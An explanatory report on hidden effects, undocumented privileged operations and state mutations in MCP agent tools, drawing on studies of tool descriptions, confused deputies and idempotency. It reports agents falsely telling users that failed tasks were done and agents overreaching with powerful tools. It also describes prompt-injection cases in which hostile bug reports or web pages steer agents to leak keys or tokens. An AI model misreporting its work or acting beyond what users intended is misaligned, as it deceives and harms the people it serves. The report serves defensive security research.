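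Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, isolated the effect of a result's wording. He studied a research system used at the Pilsudski Institute in New York. Its tools worked correctly but left facts out of their output, such as the limits of a search or a cap on the number of results. He gave agents and automated verifiers the same results in two wordings, the original and one with the missing facts restored. In one test, the verifiers accepted incorrect answers 90 times out of 90 with the original wording and rejected them 90 times out of 90 with the repaired one. The omitted facts concerned the completeness of a search, not side effects, but a verifier that reads only the result would depend just as much on its wording if side effects were omitted.

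Agents handle a failure well when the tool reports it. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents invented the missing value in at most 1.2% of cases when a tool returned an error. When the tool returned "ok" without a usable value, they invented one in 3.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the type of failure and the instructions.

Users can also learn of an action from other evidence, such as a broker's email confirming an order, a charge on a bank statement or a missing folder. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents misusing files. Where a report showed whether the user had noticed the harm, 83% had noticed immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% remained unaware. These figures probably overstate how often users notice harm, since people mostly report harm that somebody has noticed. They also cover damage by agents in general, and a lost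 folder is easier to spot than a changed permission.

The agents in these reports did worse than the users. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. An agent can also misreport its own work. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that claimed to see a reservation page it had never captured, entered the flights in a real calendar and told the user the booking was complete.

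Logs help if somebody reads them and the effect looks unusual. Errico and colleagues warn that logging may miss an attack that resembles normal use. For example, an email tool's log will list many sent emails whether or not a stranger receives copies. Account notices are harder for a tool's developer to suppress because another company sends them, but they arrive after the order or payment has gone through.

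### Four places where an undocumented ability can sit

The argument so far assumes that the missing information is about a tool the agent calls. Researchers also call an ability "undocumented" when it is missing from a README, the introductory page of a code repository. Li and colleagues compared servers' code with READMEs and similar files, which the model normally doesn't see. An ability's location in the server's code determines who lacks information about it and whether an agent can trigger it.

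| Where the ability sits | Who is uninformed | Can an agent trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| A tool that the model sees but the README omits | Whoever installed the server on the strength of the README | Yes, knowingly |
| An extra effect inside a described tool | The model and the user | Yes, unknowingly |
| A promised safeguard that the code lacks | The model and the user, who both expect a check | Yes, with an ordinary call |
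| A function in the repository that no tool reaches | Whoever relies on the README | Not by calling a tool |

If a README leaves out a tool that places orders, the tool's own description may still be accurate, in which case the agent isn't misled about what the tool does. But the agent may misread a request, as agents did in 15.2% of the benchmark runs above, and use a tool that the user didn't know they had given it. A clear approval prompt could still prevent this, because it would name the tool and let the user refuse.

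An extra effect inside a described tool, such as the PDF upload, fits the four-premise argument exactly. The prompt can't correct the user's mistake, and every call may repeat the effect.

When a tool lacks a safeguard, as the one that submits orders to the MAX exchange does, whether the result is unsanctioned depends on the user's request. A user who wrote "sell my shares now" asked for the sale, even though the promised confirmation never appeared. But if the user wrote "see whether I should sell", an agent might submit the order expecting the user to be asked for confirmation, and so make a sale the user never agreed to.

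A function that no tool reaches is usually the least urgent, because the agent can't call it through MCP, however alarming its name. It might still run in other ways. Zhao and colleagues point out that a local server's startup code runs as soon as the host launches the server, before the user or the model does anything. A coding agent that can run commands might execute the function directly, and a later version of the server might offer it as a tool. If none of this applies, the function is a reason to inspect the server more closely but not evidence that an agent can do harm with it.

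### What experiments have tested

Li and colleagues leave open how agents form beliefs from tool descriptions, and whether a harmless-sounding description makes them less alert to undocumented effects. Shi and colleagues inferred the consequences of their real cases from the code, without observing agents using the tools. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested directly whether agents notice an undisclosed effect.

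In some experiments, agents called tools that did more than their descriptions disclosed. The tool logic test by Zhao and colleagues was one, but it recorded only whether anything stopped the attack. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) studied tools that web pages offer to an agent. Its malicious tools sent data to an attacker as soon as the agent called them, and the researchers varied the description, the input schema and the read-only hint to compare how much each led the agent to choose a harmful tool. They did not measure whether the agent would realise afterwards what the tool had done.

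Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested false results rather than hidden effects. They corrupted the output of a web search, a code executor and a second model acting as an assistant, and gave it to 14 models. For every tool, agents adopted the corrupted result more than a third of the time on average, rising to 68.0% for web search. Some adopted it even after questioning it in their reasoning and stating the correct answer. These agents could at least compare a false answer with what they already knew, whereas a correct weather report gives no hint that the tool has also saved the search.

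Xu and colleagues ran the closest controlled experiment. They built a small calendar, task list and mail service, each with two versions that differed in one detail. For example, the calendar's field for participants was `attendees` in one version and `guests` in the other. Some agents completed a task on one version and then received a similar task on the same version. Others were switched to the other version for the second task without being told. A third group did only the final task. The service accepted outdated calls with the same reply as correct ones, so an agent that wrote `attendees` when the field was `guests` created a meeting with no participants and still received an acceptance message.

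The researchers ran 12,624 episodes with six models. When the documentation was complete, agents without earlier experience succeeded in 88% to 100% of tasks, depending on the type of change. Agents with outdated experience succeeded in only 26% to 49%, and in 347 of their 348 failed runs they told the user the task was done. At most 6% of experienced agents looked at the documentation before making their first change.

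Agents that made the outdated call and then read back what the service had saved corrected the error in 94 of 97 runs. Telling agents to check the saved data raised success from 46% to 91%, but more than doubled the number of model calls. Showing them the data automatically helped less, raising success from 45% to 79%. In 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent received a record showing the wrong data and did nothing about it.

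If agents often fail to check the change they meant to make, they may be even less likely to notice hidden effects they have no reason to expect. However, several of the models were light ones, such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Muse-Glimmer-30B, and flagship models might do better. The models also varied widely. Qwen3.8-Flash read back every change and nearly always recovered, while three others never read any back when the documentation was complete.

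Reading back also works better in this experiment than it would for finding a hidden effect. The agent knew which meeting it had tried to create and could look it up. An agent that has converted a PDF can check that the text is correct, but this won't reveal the upload. If it looks for side effects with another tool from the same server, it is relying on the same developer.

A direct test would need two servers with identical descriptions, one of which has an additional effect. That effect would have to leave a trace the agent could find, such as a log entry or an unexpected field in a record, because otherwise the agent would have nothing to notice. Researchers could then measure how often agents look, whether they tell the user and whether they call the tool again.

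## Undocumented privileged operations

For agent tools, it is useful to call an operation privileged when it needs authority beyond the tool's stated task. Reading a file is then privileged for a calculator but not for a file reader. Programmers usually use the term for operations that the operating system reserves for an administrator, such as installing a driver or opening another user's files. That meaning is too narrow for agent tools because a local server with only the user's own rights can read their tax return or end their other programs.

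### What a task needs

The definition follows from least privilege, an old computer security rule. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) defines the rule as accessing resources with only the privileges needed to complete the job, and adds that organisations rarely achieve this. In one vendor's analysis of cloud accounts, identities used only 1% of the permissions they held.

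The alternative is to classify operations by kind. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*, built a scanner that looks for file access, network requests and command execution, regardless of the server's purpose. In one of their usage examples, the scanner rates file access as high risk for a server whose job is to read local reports. Classifying by kind also flags many servers. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, examined 2,562 MCP applications and found network functions in 1,438 and system-resource functions in 1,237. This classification helps an auditor decide where to look first, but it can't show that a server has more authority than its job requires.

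What a task needs is sometimes unclear, so a tool's authority should be judged against a reasonable implementation of the task rather than the one that needs the least access. Even a calculator's task includes reading its own program files, and perhaps a setting that says whether the user writes decimals with a comma. There may also be several ways to do the same job. One developer writes a PDF converter entirely in Python, while another has the tool start a separate conversion program. Starting a program isn't strictly necessary, but hardly anyone would object if the tool always starts the same converter and gives it only the chosen file. The authority becomes excessive when the tool can start any program.

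### From an innocent request to a privileged act

Suppose a user asks an agent to restart the preview of a website. Yesterday, the preview tool saved the preview's process ID, the number the operating system uses to identify a running program. The preview has since crashed, and the system has given its number to the user's database. The tool ends the process with that number, which is now the database, then starts a new preview and reports success. Restarting a preview implies the power to end the old preview, but not another program that has since been given its number.

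It can be just as easy to overlook that a tool runs commands. Suppose a user downloads a stranger's project and wants to inspect the code before running any of it. The user asks which outside libraries the project uses. The tool, described as "List a project's dependencies", gets the answer by starting the project's build program, which runs scripts that the stranger wrote.

The tool `save_server`, which Shi and colleagues inspected by hand, changes file permissions without disclosing it. Its description is "Save the generated server code to a file". The code writes the file and then sets its permissions to 755, which lets the owner read, change and run it and lets every other account on the machine read and run it. Saving text doesn't require this. Most users probably wouldn't mind, because the text is a program that somebody presumably wants to run, and many systems let other accounts read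 new files anyway. The change matters more on a shared machine whose administrator has made new files private by default. If the generated code contains a password, every other account on that machine can then read it.

The echo tool that returned a secret key is a much clearer case of excess, because repeating a message needs no credentials. The code reads the key from an environment variable, a setting that the server receives when it starts. Many legitimate servers read such variables, such as a weather server that needs a key to log in to a forecasting service. But the echo tool puts the key into its reply, so a user who asks the agent to test the connection gets back the key along with the test message. The reply enters the model's conversation, which the host may log or send to a model provider, and the model could copy the key into a later call to another tool. If nobody has set the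 variable, the reply contains no secret, so the harm depends on how the user configured the server.

Unlike most hidden effects, this one is visible in the result. An agent that notices this could warn the user to replace the key, but by then the key has already left the server.

### Can an agent call killtree?

Li and colleagues use the package mcpx-py, which they call a general-purpose MCP development framework, as their example of an undocumented privileged operation. They report that it contains a function, `killtree`, that takes a process ID and ends that process and all its descendants. The documentation doesn't mention the function. They conclude that attackers could use `killtree` to stop critical services.

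Dylibso, which makes *mcpx-py*, describes it differently on PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, as a library for interacting with language models using tools from mcp.run, an online service. On the page for an earlier release, Dylibso calls it "An mcp.run client for Python". A client calls the tools that servers offer. The page shows how to chat with a model, list the available tools and call one of them, but it doesn't show the library offering its own functions as tools.

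An agent could reach `killtree` through MCP only if somebody registered a tool whose code calls it and supplies a process ID. Li and colleagues don't name such a tool or trace a path from a model's call to the function. Their analysis program, MCPDiFF, wouldn't necessarily reveal whether a path exists, because it treats any function that no other function calls as an entry point, including a leftover helper that nothing uses. It also works from the README and similar files, so the finding doesn't involve a tool description.

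The claim about attackers is weak for another reason. Someone who can call a Python function inside the user's program can already run code with the user's rights and end processes with Python's standard library, so `killtree` would save them only a few lines of code.

It probably exists for cleanup. A client often starts servers as separate processes, which may start others, and the client has to end them all when the user quits. The official Python software from Model Context Protocol contains similar code, which signals a whole group of processes to stop and then waits for them to exit.

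A client can end up in a study of servers because catalogues mix the two. The *mcpx-py-dylibso* page in Drio's online directory gives instructions for adding the library to Claude Desktop as a server. Li and colleagues collected their sample from other marketplaces, but a similar mistake there would explain why it included mcpx-py.

The case therefore shows that a package can contain a powerful undocumented function, but not that an agent could end a process by accident. Evidence of a registered tool that calls `killtree` would change that conclusion.

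PyPI's *kill-process-mcp* page documents a server that lets agents end processes. Its `process_kill` tool "Terminates the selected process (with extreme prejudice!)". In practice it is more dangerous than `killtree`, because a model can call it and might choose the wrong process. But the page discloses that the tool ends processes, so anyone who reads it before installing the server knows this.

### The confused deputy

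A program can also misuse its authority because of what somebody asks it to do, even when its developer has hidden nothing. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, recorded usage statistics in a protected folder, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file there. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

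Hardy explains why the obvious repairs fail. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output to the protected folder, but some users might have legitimate access to files there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but the folder held other sensitive files. The debugging code was correct until somebody gave the compiler the extra permission. The compiler then had authority from two sources, the user and the company, and no way to specify which one to use.

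His remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name. A user without access to the billing file would not have a capability for it.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) reduces the problem to four conditions. U is the user, D is the deputy and (o, r) is a right r over an object o, such as the right to write to the billing file.

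1. `(o, r) ∉ Priv(U)`: the user doesn't have the right.
2. `(o, r) ∈ Priv(D)`: the deputy has it.
3. U sends D a request.
4. As a consequence of the request, D exercises the right.

The first condition excludes many undocumented privileged operations. A weather tool that secretly ends its user's programs or reads their keys isn't a confused deputy acting for that user, because users are allowed to do both themselves. It is closer to what Hardy calls the companion problem, the Trojan horse, which exploits the authority users give it by running it.

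An agent's tool becomes a confused deputy under prompt injection, when the request really comes from an outsider. In an example from *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026), a web page or bug report leads a coding assistant to have a tool fetch an access token "for debugging". The tool has a right to the token that the outsider lacks.

Shared logins can cause the same problem without any hostile text. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) reports that MCP servers commonly obtain authorisation once, store the result and reuse it for later calls. If such a server is reachable over a network, a second caller may be able to use the first caller's login. Shen and colleagues use "confused deputy" more narrowly, for servers that pass sign-ins on to an outside service. If all users share one client ID with that service, an attacker may be able to reuse an earlier user's consent and skip the consent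 screen.

*Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) defines the confused deputy problem in terms of the request rather than the person. A deputy is confused when a request causes it to use authority that doesn't belong to that request. Under this definition, a weather request carries no authority to end programs, even if the user who made it could end them by hand. This fits undocumented privileged operations much better, but somebody has to decide what authority each request carries.

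### Inferring a tool's proper scope

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, tried to automate a similar decision for file access. They study what they call filesystem capability laundering, in which an outsider influences a tool's arguments so that it reaches files beyond its proper scope. A tool t has this flaw when

`Reach(t) ⊄ B(t; d)`

Reach(t) is every file access that an outsider could cause by influencing the tool's arguments. B(t; d) is the access that the tool's description and set-up d justify. The set-up matters because a general file reader may have permission to open anything, while a tool for one project should stay inside that project's folder.

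Their main example is `git_add`, from Anthropic's server for Git, the standard system for tracking versions of code. The tool adds files to the list for a project's next saved version, but it didn't check that the files were inside the project. A hostile bug report could therefore lead an agent to add a private key from elsewhere on the disk. Calling the server again to show the pending changes would then return the key's contents. *CVE-2026-27735* (2026), a record from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw medium severity (6.4 out of 10) and advises upgrading to version 2026.1.14 or newer.

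The description of `git_add` could be accurate, because the tool does add files, so comparing the description with the code might not have exposed the problem. A user was more likely to notice it than a hidden effect, because an approval prompt can show the tool's arguments, which include the file's path.

A related tool, `git_init`, could turn any folder the user can write to into a Git project, including the one where the user keeps login keys. Later Git calls could then read those keys without leaving the project, so checking only those calls would reveal nothing wrong. The maintainers removed the tool. The official advisory credits Yarden Porat, not the researchers, with the first report, though one of the researchers wrote the fix.

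MCP-FSD, the program that Huang and colleagues built, infers a tool's scope in four steps:

1. It collects the folders named in the server's launch settings, the inputs that take a path, and the tool's description.
2. A language model drafts a list of locations the tool may use.
3. The program extends the list to cover files that the source code needs in order to run, such as libraries.
4. It divides the list into locations the tool may change and locations it may only read.

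For `git_add`, this gives read and write access to the project folder and read-only access to the libraries.

Step 3 makes the method less suitable for finding secret behaviour. The program looks for file paths written into the code and includes in the proper scope any that it identifies as necessary for the tool to run. If a developer had written a hidden read of the user's keys into the tool, the program might add the keys to that scope. This may be a reasonable choice for Huang and colleagues, who are looking for honest code that outsiders can steer.

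### Screening and the three-case replay

Before testing anything, MCP-FSD uses a language model to look through the source code for paths that reach a file operation without a sound check. Four filters then select the candidates that belong to an MCP tool, accept a path, could plausibly return a file's contents and run locally. For each one, the program plants a fake credential outside the inferred scope and a harmless file inside it, and runs three tests:

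- The malicious call, without a sandbox, must return the fake credential.
- An ordinary call, inside a sandbox that enforces the inferred scope, must succeed.
- The malicious call, inside the same sandbox, must not return the credential.

The first test shows that the tool can disclose the file. The second checks that the scope isn't so tight that the tool stops working. The third adds less than it seems to, because the credential is outside the scope by design and any working sandbox should block it. If the model wrongly confined a general file reader to one folder, the tool would pass all three tests even though its user meant it to open any file. The replay therefore confirms that a tool can cross the inferred boundary, but not that the boundary is correct.

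The researchers began with a large catalogue and lost most of it along the way:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Server listings from nine registries | 21,097 |
| Local open-source servers they tried to start | 7,222 |
| Servers they could sort by function | 4,806 |
| Servers with results from the source-code screening | 4,292 |
| Servers that the screening flagged | 2,818 |
| Instances confirmed by replay | 150 |

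The last row counts combinations of a tool and an inferred policy, not servers. The researchers also tested only selected candidates, so dividing 150 by any figure above it doesn't give the share of tools with the flaw. Nearly all the servers they could run were written in Python or for Node, a system for running JavaScript.

Huang and colleagues also found that 787 of the 4,806 sorted servers (16.4%) could use files although their main function had nothing to do with files. They treat this only as a reason to look more closely, since a server that remembers a user's preferences has to store them somewhere.

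In 136 of the 150 confirmed instances, the tool's response contained the exact fake credential. The other 14 were confirmed by other evidence, such as a file the tool had written. In 38 instances, the malicious call got past a check the developer had put in the code. These 38 are the most convincing, because a check is good evidence that the developer meant to set a limit. The rest depend more on a configured folder, the description or the model's inference to show the intended limit.

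The reported error rates are low. On a hand-labelled set of 300 tools, 99.5% of those the classifier flagged for reaching beyond their narrow task did so, and it found 97.1% of all such tools. On 297 findings about faulty checks, the equivalent figures were 95.3% and 99.3%. However, more than two thirds of the tools in the first set had the problem, and a smaller share of flags would be correct where the problem is rarer. The classifier wrongly flagged one of the 95 sound tools. At that rate, about 91% of its flags would be correct if one tool in ten had the problem, but this estimate is uncertain because it rests on a single false alarm.

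These rates also apply to the classifiers, not to the inferred scopes. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they never measured the scopes' accuracy. Doing so would require experts to write down the proper scope of many tools and compare their answers with the program's, and the experts might disagree.

### A shell tool that hides nothing

A server might offer a tool described as "Run a shell command and return its output". A shell is the program that carries out typed commands, and a user can do almost anything on the machine through it. The description is accurate, and it discloses every possible effect in the sense that it rules none out, so there is no mismatch under Shi and colleagues' definition. No operation exceeds the stated task either, because the task is to run whatever command the tool is given. Dylibso's page has a milder example, a tool called `eval-js` that runs the JavaScript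 it receives.

With a tool like this, it is useful to compare the command with the user's request. If someone asks why their disk is full, the agent can measure the folders, but deleting the largest one goes beyond the request. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) evaluates agents this way, defining the authority sufficient for each task and counting an agent's use of anything more as an error. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) calls the problem implicit privilege escalation, in which the agent uses permissions the user validly granted but goes further than the user intended. In such cases the agent has made the mistake, and the shell tool's developer has not misled anyone.

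A programmer who wants a shell and knows what it can do can meaningfully consent to a tool described this broadly, although one could argue that nobody can consent to "anything". Still, an honest description doesn't make the tool a good choice for every task, and agents often choose more powerful tools than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six picked an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases although a more limited one would have sufficed. Training can help somewhat. Tu and Tu trained a small model to prefer less authority, and in a follow-up with 400 tasks its excess-authority errors fell by 6.99 percentage points. They don't regard such training as a replacement for permission checks or sandboxing.

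The approval prompt can at least show the user the command, unless they have already chosen "Always Allow". But this is little help when the command only starts a script, because a prompt that shows `./setup.sh` doesn't show what the script contains.

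## Hidden state mutations

A state mutation is a lasting change to stored data, settings or accounts. An undocumented privileged operation may make no such change, as when a tool reads a secret key. The two harms overlap when a tool described as a lookup writes data, because a lookup doesn't need write access. But a tool can also make a hidden change using only the access its task requires. A tool described as "Add an appointment" must be able to write to the calendar, and the same access lets it delete whatever was already in that slot.

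A tool that sorts a list in memory, or writes a temporary file and deletes it before replying, causes no mutation. It does cause one if it crashes and leaves the temporary file on the disk.

A mutation is hidden if someone who read the tool's name, input schema and description would not expect it. Disclosure can be implicit, as when "Rename a file" implies that the old name will be removed. A tool might also report the change in its result, but by then the first call has already made the change.

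### Asking a question should not change the answer

Programmers had a rule about hidden state changes long before agents existed. In *OOSC2* (1997), the second edition of his textbook *Object-Oriented Software Construction*, Bertrand Meyer divides a program's operations into commands, which modify objects, and queries, which return information about them. *Right and wrong* (2022), a paper on language design, gives a bank account's *balance* as a typical query; a deposit would be a command. Meyer's principle of command-query separation, which he states informally as "asking a question should not change the answer", forbids queries from having side effects that a caller could notice.

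He illustrates the problem with a function `n` that adds one to a stored number and returns the new value. If the stored number starts at zero, `2 * n` gives 2 because the function runs once, but `n + n` gives 1 + 2 = 3 because it runs twice. Arithmetic, like any other reasoning that treats the function as a plain value, no longer works as expected. An agent reasons this way whenever it looks something up once and relies on the answer for the rest of a task.

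Meyer calls any change to an object's stored data a concrete side effect. It is also an abstract side effect if it can change the result of a query available to callers, and only abstract side effects break the rule. One of his permitted examples finds the largest number in a list by moving a position marker along it, then puts the marker back where it was. Another stores a complex number either as two coordinates or as a distance and an angle, and converts between them when a caller needs the other form. Both are allowed because they change stored data without changing the result of any query callers can make.

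For agent tools, the test for a state change has to cover more than the tool's own answers. A search tool that saves a copy of every document it opens will return the same results next time, but a program that lists the disk's contents will now show the copies. The change should count as a mutation if any other tool, program or person could come across it.

Abstract side effects are hard to detect automatically. *CA004*, a rule in the code checker for Meyer's language Eiffel, flags any function that calls a procedure or assigns a new value to an object's stored data. According to the rule's documentation, some useful functions do this without any externally visible change. Meyer writes that no compiler can tell that the position marker ends up where it started.

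Agent tools can't fully follow the principle of command-query separation. Fowler (2005), in *Command Query Separation*, summarises it as requiring that commands return no value, but every MCP tool call normally produces a result. Returning information is therefore no evidence that a tool only reads.

### What a web request may change

HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages, has a more lenient rule. Each request names a method, such as GET to fetch something or DELETE to remove it. The current standard, Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke's *HTTP Semantics* (RFC 9110, 2022), calls a method safe if its defined meaning is essentially read-only, so that the client neither requests nor expects any change on the server.

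A server may still change state when it handles a safe request. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, a reference page for web developers, gives logging and statistics as examples. These changes are acceptable because the client didn't ask for them and a safe request shouldn't burden the server unnecessarily. Unlike Meyer's rule, which concerns what a caller could notice afterwards, the HTTP rule concerns what the client asked for.

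MDN explains that browsers can fetch pages in advance because safe HTTP methods shouldn't cause harm. If a developer makes a "delete" link work through GET, a browser that fetches links in advance could delete the item before anyone clicks. The browser would have behaved correctly, as would an agent that called a supposed lookup tool that deletes records. Under MCP, however, lookups and deletions are both tool calls, so the agent depends on the description and perhaps an optional read-only annotation to tell them apart.

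### From a log line to a deleted record

Both rules help in judging how serious a hidden mutation is.

| Change | Example | What someone could find different later | Usual seriousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log line | A server records the time of each search | Nothing outside the log | Trivial |
| Query history | A weather tool stores every city the user asks about | A list of places that interest the user | Minor or moderate |
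| Profile | The same tool makes the latest city the user's home city | Other tools' answers and suggestions | Moderate |
| Permissions | A file-search tool opens a folder to every account | The same files, which other accounts can now delete | Serious |
| Deletion | A lookup tool deletes the record it looks up | A missing record | Serious and often permanent |

Logging is usually harmless and sometimes required. *Applications and their side effects* (2015), a programmer's essay on command-query separation, describes auditing as perhaps the most common reason a query has to write something, and notes that the law requires auditing in some fields. A hospital may need to record who opened a patient's file. But a log that contains the full text of each question amounts to a query history.

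Shi and colleagues' weather tool stores the history and also updates the user's profile. If the update changes the home city, a user in Leeds who asks about the weather in Oslo before a holiday might later ask the agent for a nearby dentist and get a list of dentists in Oslo. A stored history may never affect anyone if no program reads it, but a profile exists so that other programs can act on it.

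The file-search tool in Shi and colleagues' taxonomy sets the folder's permissions to 777, a Unix code that lets every account on the machine list, add, rename and delete files there. The `save_server` tool used 755, which doesn't let other accounts write. Each file's own permissions still control who can read its contents. An agent that compared the files before and after the search would find them identical, because the harm comes later, when somebody else uses the access.

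The order in the table is only a guide. Deleting a cache file matters less than changing a profile, and a wrong entry in a medical profile could matter more than most deletions.

### What zerops-mcp shows

Li and colleagues use the server zerops-mcp as their example of a hidden mutation. They report that it is documented as a read-only GitHub integration but contains an undocumented function, `updateUser`, which modifies user information. They conclude that someone could abuse the function to tamper with data or leak private details. They don't quote the documentation, show the function's code or give the repository's address.

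A public repository with this name exists, but catalogues give conflicting descriptions of what it does. LangDB's *Zerops Documentation MCP Server* (2025) describes a server that manages GitHub repositories, works with files and creates pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code), none of which is read-only. But the settings on the same page seem to belong to a different program, because they specify how often to crawl some documentation, which database to store it in and a contact address for the crawler. MCP Market's *Zerops Documentation* describes only this crawler, which indexes the Zerops documentation so that programmers can search it from a code editor.

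LangDB's description is probably a copy. The same page recommends five other GitHub servers whose descriptions have very similar wording, so the developer or the catalogue may have taken the text from one of them.

According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, the developer created the repository on 6 March 2025 and last changed it on 31 March. No GitHub users had starred it. The README that the index captured is for a plugin for Babel, an unrelated JavaScript tool, most likely because the developer uploaded third-party packages along with the server's own code. That would also help explain the repository's size of 23.1 MB. If the developer did upload them, `updateUser` could come from one of those packages rather than from the server.

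It is therefore plausible that the function exists and nobody documented it. The listings cast doubt on the "read-only" description, although Li and colleagues may have examined a different version of the documentation, or even another repository with the same name. The published evidence doesn't establish whose details the function updates. They could be in a GitHub account or in the server's own database. The evidence also doesn't establish that any tool calls the function. LangDB shows "0 tools" for the server, though this may only mean that the catalogue couldn't start it.

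If `updateUser` is itself a tool, the model can tell from its name that it changes something. Glama's *update_user* documents such a tool for Zendesk, a customer-service platform. The tool's description lists the details it can change, including the user's name, email address and role. A tool with a name like `get_user` would be dangerous if its code ran `updateUser`, but nobody has shown that zerops-mcp contains one.

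### A "safe" query and a leftover file

Shi and colleagues print simplified code for their real cases. In that code, `query_data`, the tool described as executing SQL queries "safely" on a salaries database, commits the result of every statement it runs. With the usual Python database libraries, the database discards changes if the connection closes before the program commits them. A tool that only looked up salaries would not need to commit anything.

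The developer may not have meant to mislead anyone. Many programmers call any SQL statement a query, even one that deletes a table, whereas in Meyer's book a query is read-only. The word "safely" is harder to excuse. Suppose a manager asks what the wage bill would be if everyone in sales got a 5% rise. An agent should read the salaries and calculate the new total separately. But it might instead raise the salaries in the database and read the new total, expecting a safe tool to reject the change or discard it afterwards. The manager would get the right figure, but the higher salaries would stay in the database.

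This tool may or may not change anything, depending on the statement the model writes, but the document tool makes its change on every successful call.

That tool, `process_document`, has the description "Sends document to Unstructured and returns the text content." Unstructured is an outside service that extracts text from files. The description mentions sending the document to this service but omits that the code also writes the extracted contents to a file in a folder for processed documents.

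For most users, confidentiality seems a greater worry than the disk space these files take up. If someone has the agent summarise a settlement agreement and then deletes the agreement, a readable copy remains in a folder they may never have opened. Backup software may copy it elsewhere, and someone else may find it when searching the disk. The developer could have kept the file for an ordinary reason, such as to avoid paying twice to process the same document, but most users would still want to know about it.

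### Why agents repeat calls

People tend to take less care when looking something up than when taking an action, and agents can reasonably do the same if lookups change nothing. An agent may repeat a lookup because the first answer is no longer in its conversation, to check its work, or because a second agent is handling part of the task. A user who wants fewer interruptions may also tell the host to allow lookups without asking. But if a lookup tool has a hidden mutation, each repetition makes another change. Even following the advice to read saved data back, which helped agents so much in the calendar experiment described earlier, would add to the damage if the reading tool also wrote something.

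Software also repeats calls without instruction from the model. Suppose the host sends a call and gets no reply for 30 seconds. The request may have been lost on the way, in which case nothing happened, or the server may have done the work and the reply was lost. The host can't tell which happened, so it must either give up on work that may be unfinished or repeat work that may be complete.

Repeating the call is harmless if the operation is idempotent, which means that doing it several times has the same intended effect as doing it once. If f(s) is the state after applying an operation f to a state s, then f is idempotent when

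`f(f(s)) = f(s)`

Setting a folder's permissions to 777 and deleting a particular record are both idempotent, but adding a line to a file is not. In *Safe and idempotent methods*, a lesson for web developers, Copes gives the example of a purchase request that creates two orders when a client sends it twice.

An idempotent operation can still do great harm the first time it runs. Repeating it may also have a further effect if something else changes the data between the two calls. For example, if a colleague notices a deletion and restores the record, a delayed retry will delete it again.

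Reschke, Snell and Bishop (2026), in *The HTTP QUERY Method*, propose a new HTTP method for complicated queries that need a long request. They define it as safe and idempotent, so that software can repeat a request automatically "without concern for partial state changes". Clients can rely on this only if the code that answers these requests makes no hidden changes.

A developer can make many operations idempotent by having the client attach a unique reference to each request, so that the server recognises a duplicate and returns the original reply. This works only if the developer treats the operation as a state change, which may never occur to someone writing a lookup tool with a small side effect.

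The July 2026 version of MCP created another way for a hidden change to happen twice, because the host now repeats a call after the user answers a server's question. If the server's code makes the change before asking the question, it could make the change again on the second call. A careful developer would put the question first, but the tool's description does not show whether the developer did.

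### A stock check that reserves stock

In an invented example, a shop has 40 desk lamps in its warehouse, and its server offers a tool called `check_stock` with the description "Return the number of units available". The code counts the lamps that nobody has reserved, reserves one for the caller and returns the count. The description doesn't mention the reservation.

The developer may have reused code from the shop's checkout page, where reserving a lamp makes sense because another customer could otherwise take the last one before the first customer paid. Meyer considers a similar objection, that programs sharing data need operations which read and change something in a single step. He would keep reading and changing separate, and give one caller exclusive access while it does both. For a tool, naming it `reserve_item` and describing what it does would be enough.

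The shop's manager asks an agent to check the lamps every ten minutes and report after 30 checks. Nobody buys a lamp all day. Each check returns the number of free lamps and then reserves one, so the first check returns 40, the second 39 and the last 11. After the last check, 30 lamps are reserved and 10 are free.

The agent reports that the shop has sold 29 lamps in just under five hours and will run out in less than two more. Each number it read was correct at the time, but its own checks caused the entire trend. The manager might cancel a planned discount or order more lamps. A customer who wants 12 lamps can buy only 10, although all 40 are still in the warehouse.

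The outcome depends heavily on how the developer wrote the reservation:

| What each check does | Last number returned | Lamps reserved after 30 checks |
|---|---|---|
| Only counts | 40 | 0 |
| Sets the caller's reservation to one lamp | 39 | 1 |
| Adds a reservation that expires after an hour | 35 | 6 |
| Adds a lasting reservation | 11 | 30 |
| Adds a lasting reservation, and the host retries three checks after lost replies | 8 | 33 |

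Setting the reservation to one lamp is idempotent, so 30 checks do no more harm than one. Expiry also limits the damage, because only the six most recent reservations are still active after any check. The retries add reservations that are easy to miss, because the agent's conversation might show only 30 checks while the warehouse has 33 reservations.

An agent that suspects the tool could test it by varying the time between calls. Real sales depend on elapsed time, whereas this tool's reservations depend on the number of calls. If the agent waited an hour and the count still fell by exactly one, the tool would be the likely cause. This test works because the mutation changes the count the tool returns, so it would not reveal a stored query history or a leftover file.

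### What it takes to undo a change

Before users can reverse a hidden mutation, they have to know that it happened. They then need to find every change the tool made, know what was there before and have permission to restore it. They also need to know whether other people or programs have since acted on the altered data.

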